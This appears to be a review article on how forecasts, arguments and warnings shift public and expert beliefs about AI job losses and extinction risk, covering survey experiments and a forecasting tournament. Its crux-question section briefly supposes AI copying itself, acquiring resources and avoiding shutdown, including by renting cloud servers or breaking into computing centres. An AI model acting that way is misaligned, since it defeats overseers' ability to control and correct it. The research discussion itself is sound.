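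They call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn", which is accurate for a single reading of a short text, but the beliefs can change over time. The Pew Research Center report *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) describes growing concern in that group, and YouGov's figures for liberals rose by 19 points in three years. People probably change their minds in response to using AI, reading about it for months and hearing what their friends think.

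Another, simpler reason why policy support might not depend on the date is that someone who favours retraining because AI will take jobs can favour it whether the jobs disappear in 2030 or 2060. A very near date might even weaken the case for retraining, since no government could retrain a country's legal clerks in two years. The case for limiting automation depends more on timing, but people also support or oppose limits for reasons unrelated to AI, such as their view of government.

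All these results date from 2024. The year 2026 was then about two years away but is now nearly over, so a faithful repeat would need vignettes for roughly 2028, 2032 and 2062. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and forecasters who name 2027 or 2028 are no longer unusual. A near date should have more effect today if disbelief was the main obstacle in 2024, but about the same effect if the main obstacle is that policy views don't depend on dates.

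### A politician's story about AI

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) varied the story they told participants about AI, but gave no date for its arrival. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Most participants were already pessimistic. In the control group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene, although only 24% knew that chatbots work by prediction.

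The other participants read a statement by a fictitious politician. In an optimistic version, the politician promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI. In a pessimistic version, the politician warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. In a balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain and promised both kinds of policy. The table shows each version's effect, in percentage points, compared with reading nothing.

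| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

A short text changed policy views here, whereas Menon and Zhang detected no such change. The results may still be compatible, because most of these effects are too small for Menon and Zhang to have detected reliably. With their group sizes, they would have missed even the 6.7-point effect nearly a third of the time. Battiston and colleagues also used stronger treatments. Participants had to answer every question about the statement correctly before they could continue. They then said whether politicians should intervene, right after reading a politician's promise to do so, and some may simply have repeated it.

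The effects on particular policies suggest that many people reacted to the topic more than to the argument. All three statements, including the optimistic one, raised support for regulation, redistribution and education slightly and by similar amounts. The statements' content mattered more for narrower proposals. Support for taxing robots was higher after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one, and the optimistic and balanced statements each raised support for innovation tax credits by more than three points.

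The statements mostly affected people who initially held the opposite view. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists, and the pessimistic statement made job losses a more common argument mainly among optimists. This pattern is consistent with people learning from the statements, since an optimist has more to learn from a pessimistic statement than a pessimist does. It is also consistent with pessimists already mentioning job losses so often that they had little room to mention them more.

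None of the statements made people more willing to act, and the optimistic and balanced ones made them less willing, mostly among those who had no clear view beforehand. About 43% of participants said they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, but only about 3% did. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians have little to gain from making AI an issue. That may have been true in late 2024, but a text by an invented politician with no party is weak evidence for it. A real party leader could have influenced supporters more and put opponents off.

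Reading the statements about AI's effect on the economy also made no significant difference to how likely participants thought they were to lose their own job to technology within five years. As in YouGov's polling, many workers distinguish the risk to their own job from the risk to jobs more broadly. In the Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, 10% of workers in 2025 were concerned about losing their own job to AI, while 60% expected layoffs or fewer workers in their industry. A forecast about jobs in general may change people's policy views without giving them a reason to change their own plans.

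Two months later, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences in policy views. The follow-up was smaller and could easily have missed an effect below about five points, so the pessimistic statement may still have had a small effect. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government also came between the two surveys, and either could have outweighed the few paragraphs participants had read about robots. Still, there is no sign that the effect lasted, and the effect of a published forecast that people read once and then forget would probably not last any longer.

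Demonstrations may work better than speeches, because workers who watch AI do part of their job don't have to trust anyone's forecast. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025) that showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for automation taxes and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Votes seem harder to change. In research by Borwein and colleagues (2024), which Battiston and colleagues also cite, job losses from automation and AI did not increase support for candidates who promised to protect workers the way losses from offshoring did.

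### Extinction as a campaign message

Campaigners disagree about whether to emphasise human extinction or job losses from AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about extinction had the least in every demographic group.

The researchers were campaigners from the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they wrote the paper to find ways of building public demand for AI regulation. They take extinction risk seriously and found that talking about it works badly, so the result doesn't obviously suit them, though it does support the strategy they recommend.

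Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Nuclear war is a counterexample, because the 1983 television film *The Day After* helped mobilise the public against a threat that could also have killed nearly everyone. They reply that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. This supports their third explanation but not their first, since a film about nuclear war reminds people of death as much as a warning about AI does.

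A ranking of messages also doesn't show how much any of them changes beliefs. Extinction messages could rank last and still raise concern. Jobs messages could rank first and still produce very little action, and in Battiston and colleagues' larger experiment, a pessimistic statement about jobs did not make people more willing to sign a petition. Trippenbach and colleagues also point to three years of extinction warnings without mass mobilisation, but they wrote before the uproar over Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. That attention is not mobilisation, but it makes it harder to argue that people turn away from the subject.

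### Plans and behaviour

Expert information has more varied effects on people's plans. Aoki and colleagues asked workers who did not already use generative AI whether they wanted to use it at work. In Japan, 75% of those who read the 47% figure did, compared with 70% of those who read the 14% figure. The Japanese workers may have taken a larger threat to jobs as a sign that the tool was worth having. Among Americans, the share was 63% for both figures. Raising people's estimates did not make them significantly more willing to learn about AI in either country.

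Employers in Germany reacted similarly. For *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) invited every registered tax adviser in the country to take a survey between November 2024 and April 2025. Respondents estimated what share of the core tasks in four occupations a computer could already do. Some then saw their answers next to estimates from the Federal Employment Agency's research institute: 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors.

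Most employers had guessed too low, and they raised their estimates after seeing the institute's. They raised them more for clerks and assistants than for advisers and auditors, so they were readier to believe that software could do their staff's work than their own. The difference may also reflect how far below the institute's figures they had started. They did not plan to hire fewer people or dismiss more, but they expected higher revenue and profits, almost no extra wage growth, more staff training and more use of AI. Because German law largely fixes the prices of tax services, Brüll and colleagues think the employers expected each clerk to serve more clients.

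Unlike most others, this experiment let the researchers compare answers with behaviour. They matched respondents to real job advertisements and found that the information had not changed how many vacancies the firms posted. But the institute's figures describe what computers can do now and do not forecast when firms will use them. Employers who learn that software could already do all of a clerk's tasks, while their own clerks are still busy, have good reason to conclude that technical ability does not always lead to job losses.

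Workers' reactions are less consistent. Brüll and colleagues cite two experiments. In one, by Lergetporer and colleagues (2023), workers changed their training plans after learning how automatable their occupation was. In the other, by Golin and Rauh (2022), similar information raised support for redistribution but had little effect on plans to retrain. The German employers, by contrast, planned more training. Golin and Rauh's finding on redistribution also differs from Menon and Zhang's null result on policy, perhaps because people more readily accept information about what a machine can do to their own job than a prediction of the year when machines will affect everyone's.

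Expert information can also reduce concern. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, found that a majority of people in the United States and Germany saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment. Concern fell when participants were given scientific findings on the likely effects, though the response depended on their prior beliefs. The findings predate ChatGPT, and an expert summary written today might be less reassuring.

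Several newer trials look at decisions that people would regret getting wrong. *Anticipating AI* (Fossett, 2026) is a registered experiment on how beliefs about technological progress affect decisions to learn. It was due to end on September 30, 2026. The design is hidden from participants, and the registration, last updated in February, lists no results. In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) planned to show 1,500 people a video explaining how technology can replace workers, how it can make them more productive, or an unrelated idea from economics. They planned to ask participants about policy and record whether they accept an offer to improve their skills. They had posted no results when they registered the trial in June 2026, and their videos contain no timeline.

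A good forecast is especially useful to young people choosing what to study, because the choice can affect decades of work. Huang, Mao and Shi (2026), in *AI Information and High School Students' College Major Choices*, registered an experiment that gives Chinese school students information about AI and future changes in the labour market, then asks which subject they intend to study. *Adapting to AI*, a field experiment at a large American state university, will tell some undergraduates how generative AI has changed various occupations and link their answers to university records. The trial runs until 2036, long enough to show whether students who say they will change their major do so.

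## How far do arguments and warnings move a stated risk?

Some researchers ask people for their p(doom) before and after giving them reasons to fear AI. Estimates usually rise. In December 2022, Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of the danger, surveyed 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands. According to *Paper summary*, an account of that research, their average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3% after one article or video. The group's follow-up, *AI X-risk in the News*, tested seven media items on 350 Americans in April 2023. The average rise ranged from about 4 to 11 points, and was largest for a Time essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone.

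Neither survey had a control group, so a higher second answer counts as persuasion whatever caused it.

Asking people whether they have changed their minds is less reliable still. In a pilot experiment described in *Effective AI Outreach*, 79% of respondents reported more concern about catastrophic risks after an average of three minutes with educational material. That share is far higher than in the surveys below, which compare people's actual answers. People can also miss changes in their own opinions. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) mentions an earlier experiment in which many participants gave a different answer the second time and then said that their opinion had not changed.

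### Would the answer have changed anyway?

People often answer the same question differently for no apparent reason. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same two-option questions twice in one survey, a few questions apart. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% switched answers, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had flipped a coin. Better wording barely reduced the switching, and Jenke and King attribute much of it to random variation in human judgment. Most of their questions asked people to choose between candidates or policies, so the rate for p(doom) may differ.

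The share of people who change their answer after reading an argument is a poor measure of persuasion, because answers can change by chance. Someone who thinks a risk is "somewhere between 5% and 30%" might pick a figure from that range each time, writing 10% before reading the argument and 20% afterwards without having learned anything. In a large group of such people, about as many would go down as up, and the average would hardly move. The difference between the shares going up and down is therefore a better measure. It can still mislead, because answering twice may make people think harder, and some may guess what the researcher hopes to see.

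Three additions to a survey help to separate an update from everything else:

- A control group reads something irrelevant and answers the same questions. If estimates rise by four points among people who read an argument and by three in the control group, the argument itself added one point.
- A retest group answers twice with nothing to read in between, which shows how often answers change without new information.
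- A delayed follow-up puts the question to everyone again after days or weeks, when they have had time to forget the text or hear the other side.

Asking people for an estimate before they see an argument or warning does little to distort the measured effect. Jordan and colleagues repeated six political science experiments with 13,163 Americans, and randomly chose who answered the main question both before and after the treatment. The effects were slightly smaller among people who answered twice, but the estimates of those effects were much more precise. According to an earlier calculation they quote, detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 1,000 people if researchers ask only afterwards, and 200 to 600 if they also ask before.

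### Ten arguments and a decoy

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a small 2024 poll, had a control group of this kind, and its results show why one is necessary. About 570 Americans estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would cause people "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". The question had no date. Each person then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the likelihood again.

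In the main round of four, which had 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average estimate rose about 1.3 percentage points from 24%, and the median started at 11%. If the 175 or so people who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in fifteen.

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. Participants were told to expect an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the text only argued that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Two of the ten real arguments did worse than the decoy at raising estimates, and only two seemed more compelling. The 1.3-point average for the real arguments does not subtract the change among people who read the decoy, so it does not isolate the arguments' effect.

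The compellingness ratings may be less absurd than they look. In a comment on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* at LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is often discussed, one reader pointed out that the text is a good argument that AI will contribute to music. A participant could rate it highly for that claim and see no connection with extinction. If participants did so, the ratings don't measure how well an argument supports a belief in catastrophe.

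The result of the first round was the opposite of the main result. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged, and many of those who lowered it called the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts now thinks the cause was a list of counterarguments under each argument, because estimates rose overall in the two rounds that left the lists out. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* contains the texts the poll was based on. One argument is that humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, so an AI "species" with better abilities than humans would dominate them. A counterargument is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but do not clearly dominate them.

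A person can reasonably find an argument fairly compelling and still become less worried. Someone who starts at 24% may have assumed that the experts had overwhelming reasons for concern, then read four lines followed by two unanswered objections and found the case weaker than they had supposed. However, the rounds took place at different times with different people, and the first was tiny. A more reliable test would randomly assign people within one round to see the argument alone, with objections, or with objections and replies. One reader of the poll suggested adding replies for this reason.

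How often people changed their estimates also depended on how they entered them. Those using a slider changed their estimates most often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. People choosing between buttons moved about as often as those typing a number. This surprised AI Impacts, since one button covered everything from 5% to 25% and a small change within that range would not show up. Button users also gave much lower initial estimates. Nathan Young, who worked on the poll, suspects that buttons for "below 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

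AI Impacts calls the work "small and scrappy" and says it involved no careful analysis or error checking. Some responses made little sense. For example, one participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. That one answer would lower an argument's average by 0.6 percentage points, almost half the overall rise, because each argument had about 45 participants in the main round. The ranking of the arguments is fragile, but those that raised estimates most concerned ordinary human behaviour getting out of hand, such as people using AI to develop catastrophic weapons. Arguments about AI as a new agent with its own goals ranked lower.

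Focus groups held in August 2026 also suggest that familiar or concrete dangers persuade better. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), a consultancy first tested a message that referred to the heads of AI companies, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In the second round, it replaced those references with an account of a real AI incident involving Hugging Face, and reported a sizable effect. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. But the second round used different participants and rewritten messages, so the result is worth following up but doesn't measure the effect of adding the incident.

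### Why expert opinion did worst

Of the eleven texts in the AI Impacts poll, the one about expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, even though campaigners often cite worried experts. This is probably because the text said that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction, while participants' starting estimates had a median of 11% and an average of 24%. Readers on both sites where the poll appeared noted that most people would have to lower their estimates to move towards 5%.

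Even a very small learning weight could explain the decline. With a weight of 0.1, about what Aoki and colleagues found for job forecasts, a group that starts at an average of 24% and hears the experts' figure of 5% falls by 0.1 × 19, or 1.9 points, which is more than the average rise from the real arguments. People may therefore have trusted the experts a little and lowered their estimates after learning that the experts were less worried. They may also have anchored on the last number they had read.

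Alternatively, an appeal to expert authority may irritate people and make them discount the danger. The published answers could help to distinguish this from a pull towards 5%. Among people who started at 1%, a pull towards 5% should have raised estimates, while irritation should have lowered them. Telling whether people anchored on the 5% or learned from it would take a new experiment in which some people see 5% attached to an unrelated fact.

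A LessWrong commenter proposed quoting individual experts with more extreme estimates, such as Geoffrey Hinton, and using the sceptic Yann LeCun as a comparison. If people respond to the number itself, Hinton's 10–20% should lower fewer people's estimates than 5% did. The later published version of the argument gives a range of 0.4% to 5%, which would presumably lower estimates further.

### An hour at Harvard

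A longer and livelier presentation had a larger effect, though on a very unusual audience. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superhuman AI. On March 11, 2026, he spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. According to The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), he opened by asking the audience to imagine mad scientists breeding incredibly intelligent razor crabs to control robots, factories and weapons. He spoke for 13 minutes, then the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes to question him.

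Kestin and Soares also ran the survey, reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). They asked for the probability that AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". Of roughly 180 people in the room, 129 answered before the event, 113 answered after, and 89 answered both times.

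Among those 89, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, counting each answer as the midpoint of its range. Twenty-nine people raised their answer, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. The abstract gives more prominence to the median, which rose from 50% to 70%. Because the answers were wide ranges, the median can only move in large steps, and just a few people switching from "40–60%" to "60–80%" can move it by 20 points.

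The results differed by how much people said they had previously heard about the subject. (The table omits the one person who had heard nothing.)

| Prior familiarity | People | Up | Same | Down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

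Bayes' rule predicts this pattern, because newcomers have more to learn. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers did not simply have more room to rise. However, the survey asked about familiarity only after the event, and people whose views had just changed may have been readier to say that they had known little before. Two people account for the whole decline among the self-described experts.

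Random switching cannot easily explain 29 rises against 6 falls. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, which compares two explanations of the 35 changed answers. The first treats each change as a coin flip, and the second gives each change a 29 in 35 chance of being upwards, the share they observed. Choosing the second explanation after seeing the data makes the ratio as large as possible. Of the 15 people with little familiarity, nine changed their answers, all upwards. The ratio for this group is 512 to 1 because the chance of nine heads in a row is one in 512 (2⁹).

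The ratio of 3,734 is evidence against coin flips, but it shouldn't be used in Bayes' rule as the strength of the evidence that Soares's arguments persuade people. Social pressure would also produce a run of upward answers, and the respondents had just spent an hour with an engaging speaker who was still in the room. Anonymous polling reduces that pressure, as Kestin and Soares note, but doesn't remove it. According to *Demand effects in survey experiments*, online experiments have several features that protect them from participants trying to please the researcher, and a review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. A poll in a lecture hall with no control group has fewer of those protections.

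Confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest increase among newcomers. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign of real updating. The link is evidence against pure noise, but it does little to show whether the arguments or the atmosphere persuaded people, because someone won over by a good performance would also feel more confident afterwards.

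The people who came may also have been more worried than most. Harvard University's *Harvard Science Book Talk* (2026) advertised the event with the book's subtitle, "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All". Before Soares spoke, the median attendee put the risk in the 40–60% range, and 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement. The median AI researcher gave 5% on a similar question that year, but that question didn't assume that companies proceed unimpeded. It also didn't offer ranges, whereas attendees chose from a set in which only two ranges were entirely below 20%.

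Self-selection does not invalidate the rise, but it makes it hard to say how the same hour would affect people who did not want to attend. Forty people also answered the survey before the event but not after it. If none of them would have changed their answer, the average rise among everyone who began the survey would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. If some left because they were unconvinced and annoyed, and would have lowered their answers, the average rise could be smaller still.

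The main problem is the lack of a control group, which could have heard an equally good talk on another subject or answered both surveys before Soares began. It matters less that Soares helped to evaluate his own talk, because the paper discloses his role and gives the counts, the wording and most of these limitations.

Estimates rose at the Harvard event and fell in the first AI Impacts round, although both included objections. Soares could answer each objection at Harvard, while the objection was the last thing people read in the poll. This may explain the difference, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. Tests of a "balanced" presentation should probably vary which side comes last.

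### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics also often complain that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this with 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and half of those in the second were British.

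Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read headlines about extinction, one about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and one about AI's benefits, while the fourth read none. Each group that read headlines saw five, with short introductions. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing consistent across groups. In the first experiment, participants rated what AI was capable of causing. The second introduced ratings of how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be, and the third used all three measures. None of the participants gave a p(doom) as a percentage.

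The table shows how ratings in the group that read about extinction differed from those in the group that read nothing. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and three or four would look significant by chance even if all were false.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
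|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
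| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one of the seven ratings fell, and the third experiment, which was larger, did not reproduce that result. Calculations from the published figures show that the third experiment is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4 in the perceived impact of present harms. The second and third experiments differ by more than chance would usually produce, perhaps because people in the second rated one statement of each kind and people in the third rated them all. The headlines may still distract people under some conditions, but a large and general effect looks unlikely.

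Random assignment deals with most of the problems at Harvard. Noise affects all four groups alike, so it can create a difference between them only by chance, and no retest is needed. The control group's one drawback is that it read nothing. Any five headlines about powerful AI might make people rate AI as more capable, and the rise for present harms in the first experiment is slight evidence of this. Comparing the extinction group with the group that read about AI's benefits would help isolate the effect of the warning.

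The capability question was also muddled. Participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, and a person can think AI capable of something that will probably never happen. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment, so they introduced the separate ratings of likelihood and impact. In the third experiment, participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms. Taken literally, these ratings mean that human extinction would be no more significant than biased software, which suggests that people were not using the scale to compare dangers with each other.

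The authors do not seem to have been hoping for this result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomed the finding but objected that Hoes had announced it with a reference to "sci-fi doom", and took this as a sign that any bias the authors had was against the finding.

The experiments do not test another version of the critics' complaint, which concerns institutions rather than individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result weighs against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. People can worry about several risks at once, but a parliament has limited time and a foundation cannot spend the same money twice. An experiment that asked participants to divide a fixed budget between risks would come closer to those conditions, but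 it would still provide little evidence about how institutions behave.

### Would the change last a week?

None of the three studies surveyed its participants again later, so each measured opinion only within minutes or hours of the warning. Research on other political subjects gives a rough idea of how much of the effect might last. In *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, Coppock (2017) ran 18 experiments in which people answered again after about ten days. On average, about half of the original effect remained. If that held for AI, a rise of six points at Harvard would shrink to three, and the effect of the AI Impacts arguments would shrink to well under one point.

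Persuasive effects fade at very different rates. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, found that opinion pieces moved readers by about half a point on a seven-point scale and that the change lasted at least a month. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* tested climate messages on 2,588 people. After a week, 32% of the effect remained among people who received one message and 83% among those who received three. By eight weeks the advantage of repetition had gone, and only 6–8% of people remained persuaded. Someone who hears about AI risk every week may keep a higher estimate for as long as the news continues, which a single-session experiment cannot detect.

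Coppock also found that the effects of new information last longer than those of framing, which only makes people give more weight to things they already know. The talk at Harvard probably gave newcomers more new information and worked more as framing for people who had read the arguments before. If so, the newcomers' 12-point shift should have faded more slowly than the 3-point shift among those who already knew a great deal. A second survey a month later could have tested this.

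## Do experts and forecasters change their minds?

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters spent four months forecasting global disasters and trying to persuade each other. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage design that encouraged participants to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. But neither group moved the other much on AI. The median AI expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, compared with 2.13% for the median superforecaster.

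The groups' near-term forecasts were closer together. Superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts in 2030. AI reached that standard in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, so their track records do not show which group should have moved toward the other's forecasts.

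Some readers blamed the tournament. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had not met the arguments about extinction before, and that they could not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant reported that discussion dwindled. Another, Peter McCluskey, admitted he was unprepared to explain why AI was underhyped after spending so long among people who took that for granted.

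### Eleven against eleven

The institute followed up with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would bring their views closer. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran it in April and May 2023 and reported it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given extinction from AI less than a 1% chance in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

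The two groups argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with someone from the other side, where each had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics read a series of essays by Karnofsky and questioned outside specialists on AI risk. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

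| | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours of work | 31 | 80 |
| Median estimate, start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median estimate, end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Average estimate, start | 28.4% | 0.54% |
| Average estimate, end | 23.8% | 0.46% |
| People who raised their estimate | 0 | 5 |
| People who lowered it | 6 | 4 |

(The table leaves out one sceptic who only corrected a typing error.)

Both groups moved very little. On the log-odds scale, the concerned group's median closed about 5% of the gap between the groups, and the sceptics' median closed about 3%. The sceptics look far more stubborn in percentage points, with their median closing less than a thousandth of the gap and the concerned group's closing a fifth. This is because someone at 0.10% can double their estimate and move by only 0.1 percentage points.

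Some of this movement came from events rather than persuasion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the response of governments and the public to GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly for that reason. Only one of the six cited something like a new argument, namely a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived.

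Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched the arguments the other side gave. Sceptics wrote that AI safety is a hard technical problem and that companies have incentives to be careless. Concerned participants wrote that extinction would need many things to go wrong and that killing everyone is very hard. Still, some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them, and a person can repeat an argument accurately without grasping why others find it convincing.

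Participants in adversarial collaborations in other fields rarely switch sides either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* draws on reports from 29 scholars in 13 such projects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. All 29 had completed their projects, so the sample excludes people who gave up in frustration.

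### The search for cruxes

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates of the probability of catastrophe. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. Every two weeks, the staff turned about 11 of the best into forecasting questions, for a total of 33. Participants spent roughly ten minutes on each. Four questions got about an hour each. Nearly all the questions will have an answer by 2030.

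For each question, participants gave the chance that the event would happen and their probability of catastrophe if it did. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated the probability of catastrophe if it did not, using the fact that the two probabilities, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must average to the person's current estimate. In their example, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance and gives a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happens, she would raise her estimate to 28%. If it doesn't, her estimate has to fall to 15.7%, since 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%. A question is more useful to her if both answers are reasonably likely and would lead her to very different estimates.

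The answer to a question can matter a lot to two people without reducing their disagreement. The ideal crux would be a question where they disagree about whether an event will happen but agree about what it would mean. Suppose Alice puts the probability of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and almost zero otherwise. They then disagree only about whether that growth will happen, so their disagreement would be resolved by 2030.

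The real participants were not like this. The table shows group medians for six of the questions.

| Event by 2030, unless stated | Chance of event, concerned | Chance of event, sceptical | Chance of catastrophe if it happens, concerned | Chance of catastrophe if it happens, sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
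| Economic growth above 15% in a single year, by 2070 | 43% | 2% | 26% | 0.5% |
| War between major powers | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

The growth question comes closest to the example of Alice and Bob, because the groups disagreed enormously about whether such growth would happen. But if it did happen, the concerned group's median would still be about fifty times the sceptical group's.

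The first question was one of the best for bringing the groups together. Sceptics put little weight on theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a real demonstration of dangerous abilities. Concerned participants would be somewhat reassured if years passed without one. When Rosenberg and colleagues compared individual members of the two groups, the answer was expected to narrow the median pair's gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, a reduction of about 5%.

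Part of the reason for so little change is arithmetic. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later reaching 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. The sceptics gave the demonstration a 1% chance, so they mostly expected to keep their estimates. Also, 2030 is a long way from 2100. And the groups were unsure about different things. The concerned participants' most informative questions tended to be about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI seeking power, so settling one group's doubts would often not change the other group's views.

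The list of questions may also have been poor. A LessWrong reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary could not tell whether "avoiding shutdown" meant renting space from several cloud providers, which is fairly easy, or breaking into secure computing centres. Participants who already feared AI may have pictured the alarming version, while sceptics pictured one that barely met the criteria. No one estimated what they would think if several surprising events happened together, which might move them much further than any single event.

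AI's performance in mathematics was a weak crux for both groups. By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, which almost certainly counts as a yes on this crux. The sceptics had said in advance that a yes would leave their estimate at about 0.12%.

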